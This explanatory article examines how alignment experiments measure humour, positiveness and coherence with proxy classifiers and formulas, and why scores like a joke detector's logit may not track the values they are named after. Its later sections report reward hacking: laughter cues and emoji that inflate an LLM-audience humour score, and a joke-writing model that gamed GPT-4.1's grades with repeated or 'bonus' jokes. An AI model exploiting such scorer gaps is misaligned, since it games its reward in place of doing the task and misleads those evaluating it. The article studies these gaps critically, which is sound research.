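# Classifier scores and simple text metrics as measures of humour, positiveness and coherence in alignment experiments

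## How experiments turn a value into a score

In research on aligning language models, a scorer is a program that takes a text and returns a number representing some quality of it, such as humour or coherence. Alignment means adjusting a language model so that its replies show more of the qualities people want. Researchers who want several qualities at once often measure each one with a small scorer that somebody else built and put online. They use a joke detector as a measure of humour, a classifier of film reviews for positiveness, a count of repeated word sequences for diversity, and a comparison of sentence vectors for coherence. They adjust the model until the scores go up, then report the same scores in their results.

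In these experiments, a value is a quality that the experimenters say they want more of, as people would judge it. The score is a number used as a proxy for that value, which nobody measures directly.

Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, give an example reply from a small language model tuned to score higher on humour. The prompt was a question about whether it is all right to tell one's company that the job is bad and the AI that comes with it is rubbish. The model answered, "yes, there are always exceptions to every rule, don't do it though." The reply's diversity score can be calculated by hand. Its twelve words contain eleven pairs of neighbouring words, ten runs of three and nine runs of four. None of these repeats, so the share of distinct runs is 1, the highest possible diversity score.

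Neural networks produce the other scores, and Wang and colleagues publish averages over many replies rather than scores for each one. The same model's averages before any tuning give an idea of the scales: 2.07 for humour, −1.47 for helpfulness, 0.25 for harmlessness, 0.88 for diversity, 0.43 for coherence and −3.34 for perplexity, a measure of how predictable the wording is. The reply about the company would get six such numbers, but they would not show whether anybody would laugh at it.

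### From prompts to a table of scores

The experiment starts with prompts, which Wang and colleagues took from IMDB film reviews and from a dataset, released by Anthropic, of requests that people had typed to an AI assistant. The prompts go to a base model, which is the language model before the alignment step under study. Wang and colleagues used two, OPT-1.3B and the larger Llama2-7B-chat. They limited each reply to 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so many of the printed replies stop mid-sentence.

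Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 replies from the base model and ran every scorer on every reply to get a distribution of scores for each value. Before optimisation began, they used these distributions to set each goal as a target score. Moving humour "to the 80th percentile" means that the aligned model's replies should, on average, reach a humour score that only one in five of the base model's replies exceeded.

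An algorithm then changes the model, or changes how the experimenters pick among its replies, so that the average scores reach their targets. Finally, the experimenters test the result on held-out prompts. Wang and colleagues report the average scores on these prompts and the share of cases in which the new reply outscores the old one. Both measures use the same scorers that guided the optimisation.

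Automatic scorers appeal to researchers largely because they are much faster than human raters. One of the two procedures in *MAP* chooses each published reply from 16 candidates. For 2,000 replies and six values, that means 32,000 candidates and 192,000 scores. With OPT-1.3B, the whole job, including writing the candidates, took 107 minutes on a single graphics processor. The scorers also give the same text the same score every time, so two research groups can compare their methods on the same scale.

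### The objective and its solution

Nearly all of these experiments share one mathematical core. Write x for the prompt, y for the reply, p₀ for the base model and p for the aligned model, each understood as a probability distribution over replies. Write r(x, y) for the score. The aligned model should maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p(·|x) ‖ p₀(·|x) ).

The first term is the average score of the aligned model's replies. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the aligned model has moved from the base model. It is the average of log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ) over the aligned model's replies, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The positive number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring reply to each prompt, however odd.

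This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Fix a prompt and define a new distribution

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(q/p₀) + β log Z. Put that in place of r in the objective and the terms in p₀ cancel, leaving β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ q). The first part does not depend on p at all. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when p equals q. So q is the optimal aligned model: the base model, with every reply's probability multiplied by the exponential of its score and the total rescaled.

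In this formula, a reply that has zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability, whatever its score. Only differences in score matter, because adding ten points to every reply's score changes Z but not the replies' probabilities.

For scorers that are classifiers there is a neater reading. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to say which class a text belongs to, and it yields a probability p(v|x, y) that the text belongs to class v, for instance "humorous". Let the score be the logarithm of that probability and set β to 1. The exponential undoes the logarithm, and the solution becomes

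p(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · p(v|x, y) ∝ p(y|x, v).

The last step uses Bayes' rule to show that the optimal model is the base model conditioned on the classifier labelling the reply "humorous". One could get the same distribution by drawing a reply from the base model, keeping it with the probability that the classifier assigns to "humorous", and otherwise starting again.

Suppose the base model makes a joke one time in ten and gives a plain answer otherwise, and the classifier puts the probability of humour at 0.9 for the joke and 0.1 for the plain answer. With β at 1, the weights are equal (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so the aligned model jokes half the time. Halving β to 0.5 squares the classifier's probabilities and raises the share of jokes to 90 per cent, while raising β to 2 lowers it to 25 per cent. The calculation uses the classifier's score as its measure of humour, so a plain sentence that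 scored 0.9 because it contained the words "walks into a bar" would get the same boost as the joke.

The course notes *Human Value Alignment*, which use *MAP* as their main example, present the conditional reading as the standard account of a classifier reward, as do Wang and colleagues in their appendix. Wang and colleagues' own humour score does not quite fit this reading. It is a logit, the classifier's raw, unbounded output for a class before conversion to a probability. An average of 2.07 could not be the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero. In a two-class classifier, the probability depends on the difference between the two logits, so a reply that raises both by the same amount earns more reward while its probability of being humorous stays the same.

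With several values, the single score becomes a weighted sum, λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …, in which the weights λ decide how much each value counts. The weights are hard to choose by hand because nobody knows beforehand how a weight of 3 on humour will affect helpfulness. In *MAP* (Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette), the user instead states a minimum average for each score, and the method looks for the model with the smallest KL divergence from the base model that meets all the minimums. The solution has the same exponential form, and the 2,000 pilot replies are enough to compute the weights or to find that no weights meet the minimums. Wang and colleagues also prove that weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no score can rise without another falling. The proof holds for any scoring functions, whether or not they measure human values.

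### Selecting and fine-tuning

No one can list all possible replies and reweight them, so the exact solution needs an approximation.

The simplest method is best-of-n, in which the experimenter draws n replies from the base model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues instead draw 16 replies and pick one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …). This comes closer to the exact solution as the number of candidates grows. In practice the two methods can give nearly the same results. When the target was humour alone, the weight on the humour logit came out at 16.44, so a candidate with a logit 0.2 higher than another's was about 27 times as likely to be picked.

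A reply can be selected only if it is among the candidates, so choosing from 16 draws can make it at most 16 times as likely as it is under the base model.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that makes small, bounded updates to the model's parameters towards higher reward. In the sample code in *Human Value Alignment*, the model writes a batch of replies, each scorer returns a number for each reply, the program multiplies the numbers by their weights and adds them, and PPO uses the total to update the model. The scorers in that code receive the prompt and the reply joined into one text, so the wording of the prompt can also affect the score. Fine-tuning takes longer at the start but less time per reply afterwards. For OPT-1.3B and all six values, 100 replies took about 4 minutes by selection and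 27 by fine-tuning, while 2,000 replies took 107 minutes by selection and 30 by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also has no sixteenfold ceiling, so over many steps a model can come to routinely produce text that the base model would hardly ever have written.

### Seven values and their scorers

Some scorers are classifiers, and some are reward models, which learn from human comparisons. People mark the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model until the preferred reply tends to get the higher score. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that reply A is preferred to reply B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. A reply that scores one point higher has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Since the formula uses only the difference, the zero point is arbitrary, and an average helpfulness score of −1.47 does not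 mean that the replies were unhelpful.

The remaining scorers are formulas, which compute some property of the text directly, though the ingredients may themselves come from a neural network.

*MAP* uses all three kinds.

| Value | What stands for it in *MAP* | Kind of scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | Logit from a "humor-no-humor" detector that Mohamed Dhiab published in 2023 | Classifier |
| Positiveness | Output of DistilBERT, a compact text-reading network, trained on the sentiment of IMDB reviews | Classifier |
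| Helpfulness | Output of a GPT-2 model fitted to predict helpfulness | Reward model |
| Harmlessness | Output of a second GPT-2 model, fitted to predict harmlessness | Reward model |
| Diversity | Share of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) for n = 2, 3 and 4, and a composite of the three | Formula |
| Coherence | Similarity between sentence embeddings from a network called SimCSE | Formula |
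| Perplexity | Logarithm of perplexity with the sign reversed, so that higher is better | Formula |

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, computed so that sentences with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Perplexity is low when a language model can easily predict each word of a text from the words before it. If the logarithm is natural, the base model's average of −3.34 corresponds to a perplexity of about 28, the same uncertainty as choosing among 28 equally likely words at each step.

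Of the seven measures, perplexity is the one that hardly anyone would call a human value. It is included to protect the quality of the language. In the combined runs, Wang and colleagues aim to raise humour, helpfulness and harmlessness while only keeping perplexity, diversity and coherence steady. Positiveness appears only in the film review task, where it replaces humour. The base model's average positiveness there is 0.52, which would fit a class probability better than a logit or a log-probability, so even the two classifiers in the table seem to report on different scales.

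### Where the practice came from

An early form of the practice was sentiment-controlled generation, in which researchers gave a model the opening of a film review and used a sentiment classifier to reward it for completing the review positively. The classifier suited this narrow task because it had been trained on film reviews. *MAP* still includes the task.

Rewards-in-Context, which Yang and colleagues published in 2024, was one of the methods that extended the approach to several values at once. *MAP* credits its helpfulness and harmlessness scorers to that work. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) describe Rewards-in-Context in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. During training, a program scores each example reply on every value and writes the scores into the prompt after special markers. The model learns by ordinary supervised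 training to produce replies that match the stated scores. When a user later wants a very funny reply, the prompt contains the highest humour score. With J values, the prompt states the highest score for any value whose weight is at least 1/J. Below that, the stated score falls in proportion to the weight.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared their method with Rewards-in-Context using the same GPT-2 reward models and the same joke detector. *MAP* followed at a conference in 2025. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the three scorers again within a larger set of 14 objectives. Some of the objectives have names like "helpful" and "humor". Others are named after the scorer, including one called "deberta" after the type of neural network inside it. Readers are unlikely to mistake a higher "deberta" score for progress on a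 human value, though it is computed in the same sort of way as the "humor" score.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, the latest paper in this chain, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write the user's weights into the prompt in plain English ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and train a single model to follow them. Their three main objectives are again helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and they still score humour with Dhiab's 2023 detector. Researchers can compare a new algorithm directly with earlier ones only if it uses the same scorers, which is a reason to keep them.

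*PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and instead searches for a better instruction to put before each prompt. It describes each value in words or by examples, uses GPT-4o-mini to estimate how well a reply expresses the value, and has two other large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, grade the final replies from 1 to 5. These LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to rate texts, replace the small specialised scorers. They are also proxies, but they use a description of the value, whereas the joke detector relies only on its training examples.

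### What it takes for a score to measure a value

Wang and colleagues consider what happens when a scorer is wrong. Suppose the scorer differs from the true reward r₀ by at most δ on any reply that the base model might give. They prove that the KL divergence between the model aligned to the scorer and the model aligned to the true reward is then at most 2δ(B₀ + δ)/λ_min, where B₀ is a bound on the size of the true reward and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the scores' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue becomes small when two scorers rise and fall almost together. The bound on the divergence is therefore small if δ is small and the scorers are not near-duplicates.

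However, the theorem takes δ as given. No proof can establish how far a joke detector departs from people's sense of humour, or whether δ is the same for one-line jokes and for answers about vaccines. These are questions of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after. The term comes from psychological testing. Intelligence and anxiety can't be measured directly either, so testers collect several kinds of evidence.

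A score has content validity when it covers the whole concept it is meant to measure. Positiveness in a conversation might include encouragement, warmth towards the other person or a hopeful view of a bad situation. A classifier trained on film reviews has learnt to recognise approval of a film, which is only one part of positiveness.

Two measures of the same thing should agree, which is called convergent validity. Coherence is a good test case because three of the works above measure something called coherence. *MAP* uses the similarity of sentence embeddings. Li and colleagues use a reward model trained on HelpSteer, a dataset of replies rated on several attributes. Jiang and colleagues use an LLM judge that is given a definition. One could score the same thousand replies with all three methods and check whether the rankings are similar. If they were not, at least one method would be measuring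 something other than coherence.

Discriminant validity is the converse requirement that a score should not change when only some other quality does. A humour score, for example, should not rise merely because a reply is longer, ruder or less intelligible. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of how to reward humour in conversation, made it a design requirement that the model being trained should not earn humour credit by writing nonsense or inserting cues that prime its evaluator.

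Criterion validity, finally, is agreement with an outside standard that people already accept, most often human judgement. Li and colleagues report some evidence of it for the scorers in *MAP*. The helpfulness and harmlessness models have an accuracy of nearly 0.8 on the human comparisons they were trained to predict, which means they match the human choice about four times in five. They give the joke detector an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are jokes with the share of all jokes that are flagged. But that score was measured against the labels of a joke dataset, so it is at best indirect evidence for the replies in the experiments, which answer requests about jobs, vaccines and last night's singer.

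## What a humour classifier responds to

*MAP* measures humour with humor-no-humor, a small neural network that detects jokes. Mohamed Dhiab uploaded it in June 2023 to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and Lee and colleagues were still using it in October 2026. Its score for a chatbot's reply depends on the jokes and other texts it was trained on.

### A detector with undocumented training data

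Hugging Face's *humor-no-humor* has a short model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. Dhiab started with DistilBERT, which had already learnt from a large body of English text, and trained it further on "a joke/no-joke dataset". The card gives no name or source for this dataset, and its sections on the model, its intended uses and its training data all contain the words "More information needed".

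Going by the training log on the card, the dataset had roughly 26,800 texts, since one pass through it took 1,677 steps of 16 texts each. The F1 score was already 0.942 after the first of three passes, despite a low learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. It rose only to 0.954 after the third pass, so the two classes were evidently easy to tell apart.

According to the model's version history, mohameddhiab (2023), Dhiab's username on Hugging Face, started four training runs on 22 June and last edited the model card two days later. In a discussion on the site, a user asked, "What dataset was this trained on?"

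The training examples are the network's only definition of humour. DistilBERT turns a text into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into two logits, one for "humour" and one for "no humour". During training, a program compares the logits with each text's label and adjusts the network to raise the logit for the correct class. Any feature that is more common in one class than in the other helps to reduce the error, whether it is a pun, a question mark or the word "wife".

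Other joke detectors on Hugging Face show how much the choice of examples can vary. VitalContribution's *Model Card* describes a DistilBERT detector trained on 200,000 short texts, half of them humorous. The card names two Reddit joke forums as the main source, so it is unclear where the 100,000 texts without humour came from. The developer of another detector used a private collection of about 2,000 jokes told as stories. That detector works best on jokes of 40 words or more, and its developer neither trained nor tested it on one-liners, puns or knock-knock jokes. It began as the film-review classifier that *MAP* uses to measure positiveness. A pun that scores high on one of these detectors could easily score low on the other.

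### Telling a joke from a headline

A developer who needs thousands of texts that are not jokes can easily take them from news headlines or an encyclopedia, but these differ from jokes in many ways besides not being funny. Jokes on the internet are often in the first or second person, use everyday words and end in a full stop or question mark. Headlines are full of names and often have no main verb. Encyclopedia sentences are longer and more formal.

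The model card of a joke-rating network contains the joke "I told my wife she was drawing her eyebrows too high. She looked surprised." In a study of joke quality, one of the items marked "Not Funny" is the line "Jennifer lopez, charlize theron and 10 more best-dressed stars this week". A program could label both correctly by checking for the word "I", without using the fact that raised eyebrows are a sign of surprise. A harder test would compare the joke with a version that keeps the length, the style and most of the words but is no longer a joke: "I told my wife she was drawing her eyebrows too high. She wiped them off."

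Researchers call a feature like the word "I" a shortcut when a classifier relies on it instead of the quality it is meant to detect. A shortcut doesn't lower the F1 score when the test and training texts come from the same sources, because it works on both, but it fails on other kinds of text. An assistant's reply about a vaccine, for example, is neither a Reddit joke nor a headline, so the network has to classify it by whatever features it shares with one or the other.

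The headline about Jennifer Lopez comes from *JokeEval* (Jain, 2025), an Amazon study of whether programs can tell funny jokes from unfunny ones. To guard against shortcuts, Jain chose test jokes similar in length to the training jokes. Jain also tried compressing each joke's vector from up to 1,024 numbers to 20 principal components, the directions in which the jokes differ most, so that the classifiers would use more than "simple text length or vocabulary differences". Their performance dropped considerably, and Jain concluded that the compressed vectors had lost features needed to recognise humour.

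The drop could also mean that the classifiers relied on length and vocabulary and that the compression removed some of that information. But it is doubtful that this kind of compression can remove such cues, because length and vocabulary may well be among the largest differences between jokes, in which case the 20 components would keep them. The experiment therefore doesn't show which features the classifiers used, and humor-no-humor may use different ones. Without its training texts, outsiders can only guess at its shortcuts or test for them with pairs of sentences like the two about eyebrows.

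### Telling a good joke from a bad one

An alignment experiment meant to make a model funnier needs a scorer that gives better jokes higher scores. A joke detector is not trained to do this. Its dataset gives terrible and brilliant puns the same label, so if it gives a brilliant pun a higher logit, that is a by-product of learning to separate jokes from headlines.

Jain's study shows how much harder it is to grade jokes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training jokes, and three paid annotators marked each one as funny or not funny. Jain trained several classifiers on about 400 of these jokes, half of them funny, and tested them on about 300 texts from each of three sources. The best F1 scores were 0.71 on further jokes by Claude, 0.71 on ColBERT, a public humour-detection dataset, and 0.60 on Reddit jokes.

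These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that answers "funny" every time would score 0.67 on a test in which half the jokes are funny. Jain defines F1 as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of funny jokes that the classifier calls funny, FP is the number of unfunny jokes it calls funny, and FN is the number of funny jokes it misses. Jain also asked Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model, to judge Claude's jokes. Mistral's F1 was only 0.33 with each of three prompts.

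The label "funny" is rather loose. Jain counted any Reddit joke rated above 1 as funny. The ratings come from rJokes, where a joke's score is ln(upvotes + 1), rounded to the nearest whole number. A joke with three upvotes gets a 1 and a joke with four gets a 2, so the classifiers were predicting whether a joke had received at least four upvotes.

Four hundred training jokes are also very few, so the low scores might reflect a lack of data. In *Humor Intelligence*, iamahmadyasin used a far larger set, about 340,000 jokes from rJokes, and trained networks to predict the logarithmic score of each joke. Every text in the collection is a joke, so the networks could not rely on differences between jokes and headlines. BERT-large, a network about five times the size of DistilBERT, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.423 on jokes it had not seen. This correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when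 they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

If the scores and predictions roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.423 means that the network can pick the more upvoted of two random jokes about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. DistilBERT's correlation was nearly as high at 0.412, and the best network, RoBERTa-large, reached 0.432. A simple formula based on weighted word counts reached 0.363, which corresponds to about 62 per cent correct picks, so most of what the networks could predict was available from word choice alone.

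BERT-large's predictions were typically off by 1.66 points on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about five in upvotes. The word-count formula's errors were very slightly smaller. BERT-large also rarely predicted a score of 0 or above 5, even though actual scores went up to 11. This is a particular weakness when the predictions are used as a reward for a language model, because the experimenter most needs to know which replies are exceptionally funny.

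The networks' correlation of 0.42 with upvotes is partly limited by the votes themselves. As iamahmadyasin points out, the votes come from one online community and depend on timing and on whether a joke goes viral, as well as on its quality. The same joke can do well one week and badly the next, and no program that sees only the text could predict the difference. The networks' scores may therefore correlate more strongly with people's considered opinion of the jokes than with upvotes. The correlation could also be weaker, if the networks have learnt which topics are popular on Reddit.

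Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained a reward model for conversation on Reddit votes and found that predicting votes better did not mean judging quality better. They labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40 per cent of the score of the comment it answered. With about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities, their model classified 71 per cent of unseen comments correctly. Adding information about the posts beyond the conversation's text improved its predictions, but language models fine-tuned with the version without this information gave substantially better results. Scott and Roberts had suspected that facts such as the community or the time of posting would let the reward model predict votes from cues that had little to do with how well a comment suited the conversation.

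Scott and Roberts used ColBERT to test whether fine-tuning had made their models better at humour. They report statistically significant gains for all six models. The models scored between 0.489 and 0.512 before fine-tuning and between 0.500 and 0.535 afterwards. These figures are probably accuracies on a test in which half the texts are jokes, in which case all the models were close to guessing both before and after. Even a large gain would have shown only that a model had become better at recognising jokes, which is a different skill from making people laugh.

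### Short, casual replies

Lee and colleagues give the most direct account of which assistant replies humor-no-humor scores highly. They write in the main text that humour "rewards wit and levity", and explain in the appendix on their scorers that the objective "rewards brief, casual replies over long expository ones" because they use the logit of the humorous class.

Lee and colleagues include a short description of each objective in the instructions for the model they train. The one for humour begins "keep it brief and casual" and suggests quick clarifying questions or light, playful asides. A playful aside may well be funny, but a model could follow the rest of the description without attempting a joke. When they removed the descriptions and left only the weights, such as "80% harmless", the trade-offs they could reach became worse, especially between humour and helpfulness. Telling the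 model to be brief and casual seems to have helped it score higher on humour.

It may also explain some of the apparent conflict between humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues scored replies for both qualities, using a model that they had not yet optimised for either. The two scorers put a pair of replies in the same order 36 per cent of the time for one set of prompts and 38 per cent for another, whereas unrelated scorers would agree half the time. Replies with higher humour scores tended to have lower helpfulness scores, with Spearman correlations of −0.43 and −0.35 for the two sets.

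Lee and colleagues take this as a conflict between two human values. But they describe helpfulness as a "thorough, professional, fact-rich response with details", which is nearly the opposite of brief and casual. If one scorer gives higher scores to short replies and the other to long ones, their scores will conflict even when no reply contains a joke. Comparing only replies of the same length would show how much of the conflict remains. A doctor can explain a diagnosis thoroughly and also make the patient laugh, though her explanation might get a low humour score.

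Lee and colleagues state openly that the scorer defines each objective in their experiments. Their contribution is an algorithm for balancing several scores, and for that purpose a preference for short replies is as good a target as any. But readers can be misled if they take the word "humour" on the axis of a graph in its ordinary sense.

### The sample replies in *MAP*

Wang and colleagues print some of the replies that this classifier helped to select. For each of seven prompts, they show one reply from OPT-1.3B before alignment and one from the version aligned to the 80th percentile of humour. The advice about the rubbish AI at work is one of the seven "Humor-80%" replies, and the other six are no funnier.

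When asked about life in Hollywood, the model begins, "Is it really as sketchy as these guys claim?" and advises the user to stay away. It answers a question about vaccine refusal by describing people who fear a government-run camp. Asked to name a singer at a baseball game, it replies, "Yeah! I thought he was the man, that was so awesome." When asked for a challenge, it makes some confused remarks about being rewarded for winning games. It responds to a question about tracking one's spouse with a letter to an advice columnist from a "26-year-old single male" who has been married for ten years. The contradiction may get a laugh, but it looks more like a small model failing to stay coherent than like a joke.

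The remaining prompt is about giving a homeless man food that had been in the fridge for over a week. In the humour-aligned reply, the man takes the speaker to see the beach, and somebody asks whether the food had just been given to another homeless man. In the unaligned reply, which is arguably funnier, the man throws the sandwich face down on the ground and takes a nap.

Seven examples are too few to establish which features affect the score. The replies before alignment are also chatty, so the samples can't show that the aligned model became more casual. They do show that a model can have a higher average humour score and still produce hardly any recognisable jokes in response to seven prompts. The 50-token limit makes jokes harder still, because it cuts off any punchline that comes later, while a breezy opening is always scored.

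### Starting scores of the two base models

Before alignment, OPT-1.3B's replies had an average humour logit of 2.07, compared with 0.60 for Llama2-7B-chat. OPT-1.3B is the smaller model and was not trained for conversation. It continues a prompt in the style of the web pages it was trained on, often like another person posting on a forum. Llama2-7B-chat was trained as an assistant and tends to write orderly, polite answers. If the classifier gives casual writing higher scores, that would explain the gap more plausibly than OPT-1.3B's replies being funnier, though Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

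A humour logit can be converted into an approximate probability. When training raises one of the classifier's two logits, it lowers the other by the same amount, so the two tend to end up roughly equal in size and opposite in sign. If they are exactly opposite, the probability of "humour" is 1 / (1 + exp(−2z)), where z is the humour logit. A logit of 2.07 then corresponds to a probability of 98 per cent, and a logit of 0.60 to 77 per cent.

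These are probabilities at the average logit, so individual replies will score above or below them, but the classifier apparently rates a typical reply from either model as humorous before any alignment. OPT-1.3B's replies include a question about the cost of living and a remark about how COVID-19 vaccines work. The classifier seems to label a text "humorous" roughly when it is more similar to the jokes in the training data than to the other texts, and a chatty reply meets that condition fairly easily.

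### When funny replies are rare

Even a detector that had learnt to recognise real humour would have trouble with ordinary replies, because few of them are funny. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of funny texts and correctly rejects 95 per cent of the others. In a test with 100 of each, it flags 95 funny texts and 5 others. Its F1 score is then 190 / 200, or 0.95, about what humor-no-humor achieved on its own test data.

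The table shows how the same detector would classify 10,000 replies from an assistant. The share of funny replies is unknown, so the table gives results for three assumed shares.

| Assumed share of funny replies | Funny replies flagged | Unfunny replies flagged | Share of flagged replies that are funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

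If 1 per cent of replies were funny, about five out of every six replies that the detector flags would not be funny, and its F1 score would be 0.28. The detector would make errors at the same rate as before, but there would be 99 times as many unfunny replies as funny ones. The small percentage of unfunny replies flagged by mistake would therefore outnumber the funny replies, nearly all of which are flagged correctly.

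The same problem affects an experiment that picks each reply from 16 candidates, as one of the procedures in *MAP* does. If each candidate independently has a 1 per cent chance of being funny, 15 per cent of prompts will have at least one funny candidate, while 56 per cent will have at least one unfunny candidate that the detector flags. For most prompts, none of the candidates will be funny, and the selection step will choose a reply that merely resembles a joke.

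The example favours the detector because it assumes that the 95 per cent figures from the joke dataset also apply to an assistant's replies. With OPT-1.3B, the average logit of 2.07 suggests that the detector would flag most ordinary replies as humorous. If it flagged every reply and 1 per cent were funny, only 1 per cent of the flagged replies would be funny, which is no better than picking replies at random.

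## Rewarding surprise and predicted laughter instead

A joke detector such as humor-no-humor learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may have little to do with being funny. Researchers have also tried scoring humour by using a theory of what makes a text funny, or by predicting how a listener would react. Sam Larson tried both in *Comedic Fool's Gold* and looked for ways a text could score highly without being funny.

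### Measuring surprise

The theory behind rewarding surprise is usually incongruity resolution. A joke leads the listener to expect one thing and delivers another, and the listener then finds a reading that makes sense of it. In "I told my wife she was drawing her eyebrows too high. She looked surprised," the second sentence first seems to describe the wife's reaction to the criticism, but it also describes her eyebrows. *HumorRank* (2026) gives a similar definition, which also requires a harmless context, to an LLM judge that picks the funnier of two texts.

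A broken expectation is easy to quantify because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A word with a one per cent chance has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. *Dark & Stormy* (2025), a study of sentences from a contest for the worst opening line of a novel, cites earlier findings that humorous headlines tend to be less predictable and that replacing their improbable words with more likely ones can remove the humour.

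If humour needs improbable words, the humour scorer in a multi-value experiment conflicts with scorers that reward predictable wording, such as *MAP*'s perplexity score. *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of computational humour, finds the same conflict in the basic training of language models, which favours likely text.

Surprisal alone can't serve as a humour score. A string of random words is more surprising than a pun, and insults can be surprising too. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) measured the surprisal of generated punchlines partly to find out how much of it came from stereotypes and toxic content. The position of improbable words also varies among funny texts. In *Dark & Stormy*, they were spread fairly evenly through the contest sentences, but in texts from other humour datasets they were more common in the first half, with a small peak at the end.

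### The surprise gate and the word-shuffle test

Larson wanted a model that could be good-humoured in an ordinary conversation. In the experiments, two language models work together on an office task such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. A schedule makes the partner model tease, joke, complain, swear or point out something odd on selected turns. The model under training answers in one or two sentences. It is told to reply naturally, and its instructions don't mention jokes.

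The first scorer was a gate meant to measure both surprise and resolution. A program predicted how the conversation would ordinarily continue, then made a second prediction that assumed a twist. It turned both predictions and the actual reply into sentence embeddings. To pass, the reply had to be some distance from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one that assumed a twist.

Larson tested the gate with replies whose words had been shuffled. It passed 13 of 50 shuffled replies and only 12 of 50 witty ones. A randomly chosen witty reply had a 0.511 probability of scoring higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one (the AUC), where chance would give 0.5. With so few replies, the test could have missed a slight difference in favour of the witty ones, but a useful gate would have produced a large one.

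A shuffled reply still contains all its words, and the embeddings evidently reflected the words much more than their order. Larson therefore added a fluency check, which measured how probable each reply was according to a chat model. Shuffled text is very improbable, and the check separated it perfectly from real text in the same set (AUC 1.000). But according to the project log, the gate and the check together also rejected some witty replies. A reply had to be unexpected enough to pass the gate but still probable enough to pass the fluency check.

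The gate had also failed two broader checks, on whether it agreed with an adjudicator and whether it gave a useful signal within groups of replies. The second matters because the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several replies from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the scores within a group don't reflect quality, the model can't learn from them which replies are better. The combined version failed the same checks, and Larson didn't use it or the gate in training.

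### Predicting a laugh

The scorer that Larson did use is a large language model, GLM-4.5-Air, in the role of an audience. It continues the conversation as the other participant, and a program reads off the probability that this continuation begins with laughter. If L is the natural logarithm of that probability after one of the trained model's turns, the humour score, which Larson calls taste, is

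T = average over turns of max(L + 18.4, 0) / 18.4.

The score is 0 when the predicted probability of laughter is one in a hundred million or less, and 1 when laughter is certain. The scale has to reach that low because the audience model usually assigns laughter a very low probability. In one evaluation, the average L was about −14.3, a probability of less than one in a million.

This scorer needs no theory of humour, and it takes the whole conversation into account. But it predicts how a transcript will continue, and laughter in a transcript makes further laughter more likely. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a turn raised L by an average of 6.36 nats across 500 conversations, which multiplies the probability of a laugh by about 580. A laughing emoji added 5.75 nats. "Okay." made almost no difference, while "Nice!" added 1.19 nats, so a friendly tone also raised the score somewhat.

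As a first remedy, Larson removed laughter from the trained model's messages in the copy that the audience model read, but left the partner's laughter in place. In a comparison that changed only whether the partner's laughter was present, that laughter raised taste by 0.102 on the turns that followed it. A partner's laugh may be evidence that the previous reply was funny, but the partner could also be laughing at its own joke, and the trained model would then get the credit.

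The final version removes laughter from both speakers before scoring. Larson tried it on 14 laughter cues. Eight of them, including "lol", "heh" and "Haha!", had each added 5.3 to 7.5 nats but now added almost nothing. The filter also neutralised "\*laughs\*". But "(laughs)" still added 2.06 nats, and three emoji and the emoticon "xD", which were missing from the filter's list, each added 4.4 to 5.6. Such a list will probably always have gaps, because people keep inventing ways to write a laugh.

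All of these exploits came from Larson's own probes, and the trained models did not discover them. In roughly 150,000 of the models' turns, the most common of the four missed cues appeared at most 15 times per 16,000 turns, and the others at most twice. A model that trains for longer or takes larger steps could still find the exploits.

Training against a simpler audience has gone worse. *Generating the funniest joke with RL (according to GPT-4.1)*, a 2025 post by the user agg on the forum LessWrong, describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write jokes graded by GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 graded only how funny the jokes were, the model kept repeating classic jokes. When agg added credit for originality, the model turned to absurdities and learnt to attach "bonus jokes" at the end. The rewards rose in both experiments. GPT-4.1 gave one of the jokes from the second experiment 6 out of 10 for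 humour and 7 for originality, but agg disagreed with those scores.

### Where the gains came from

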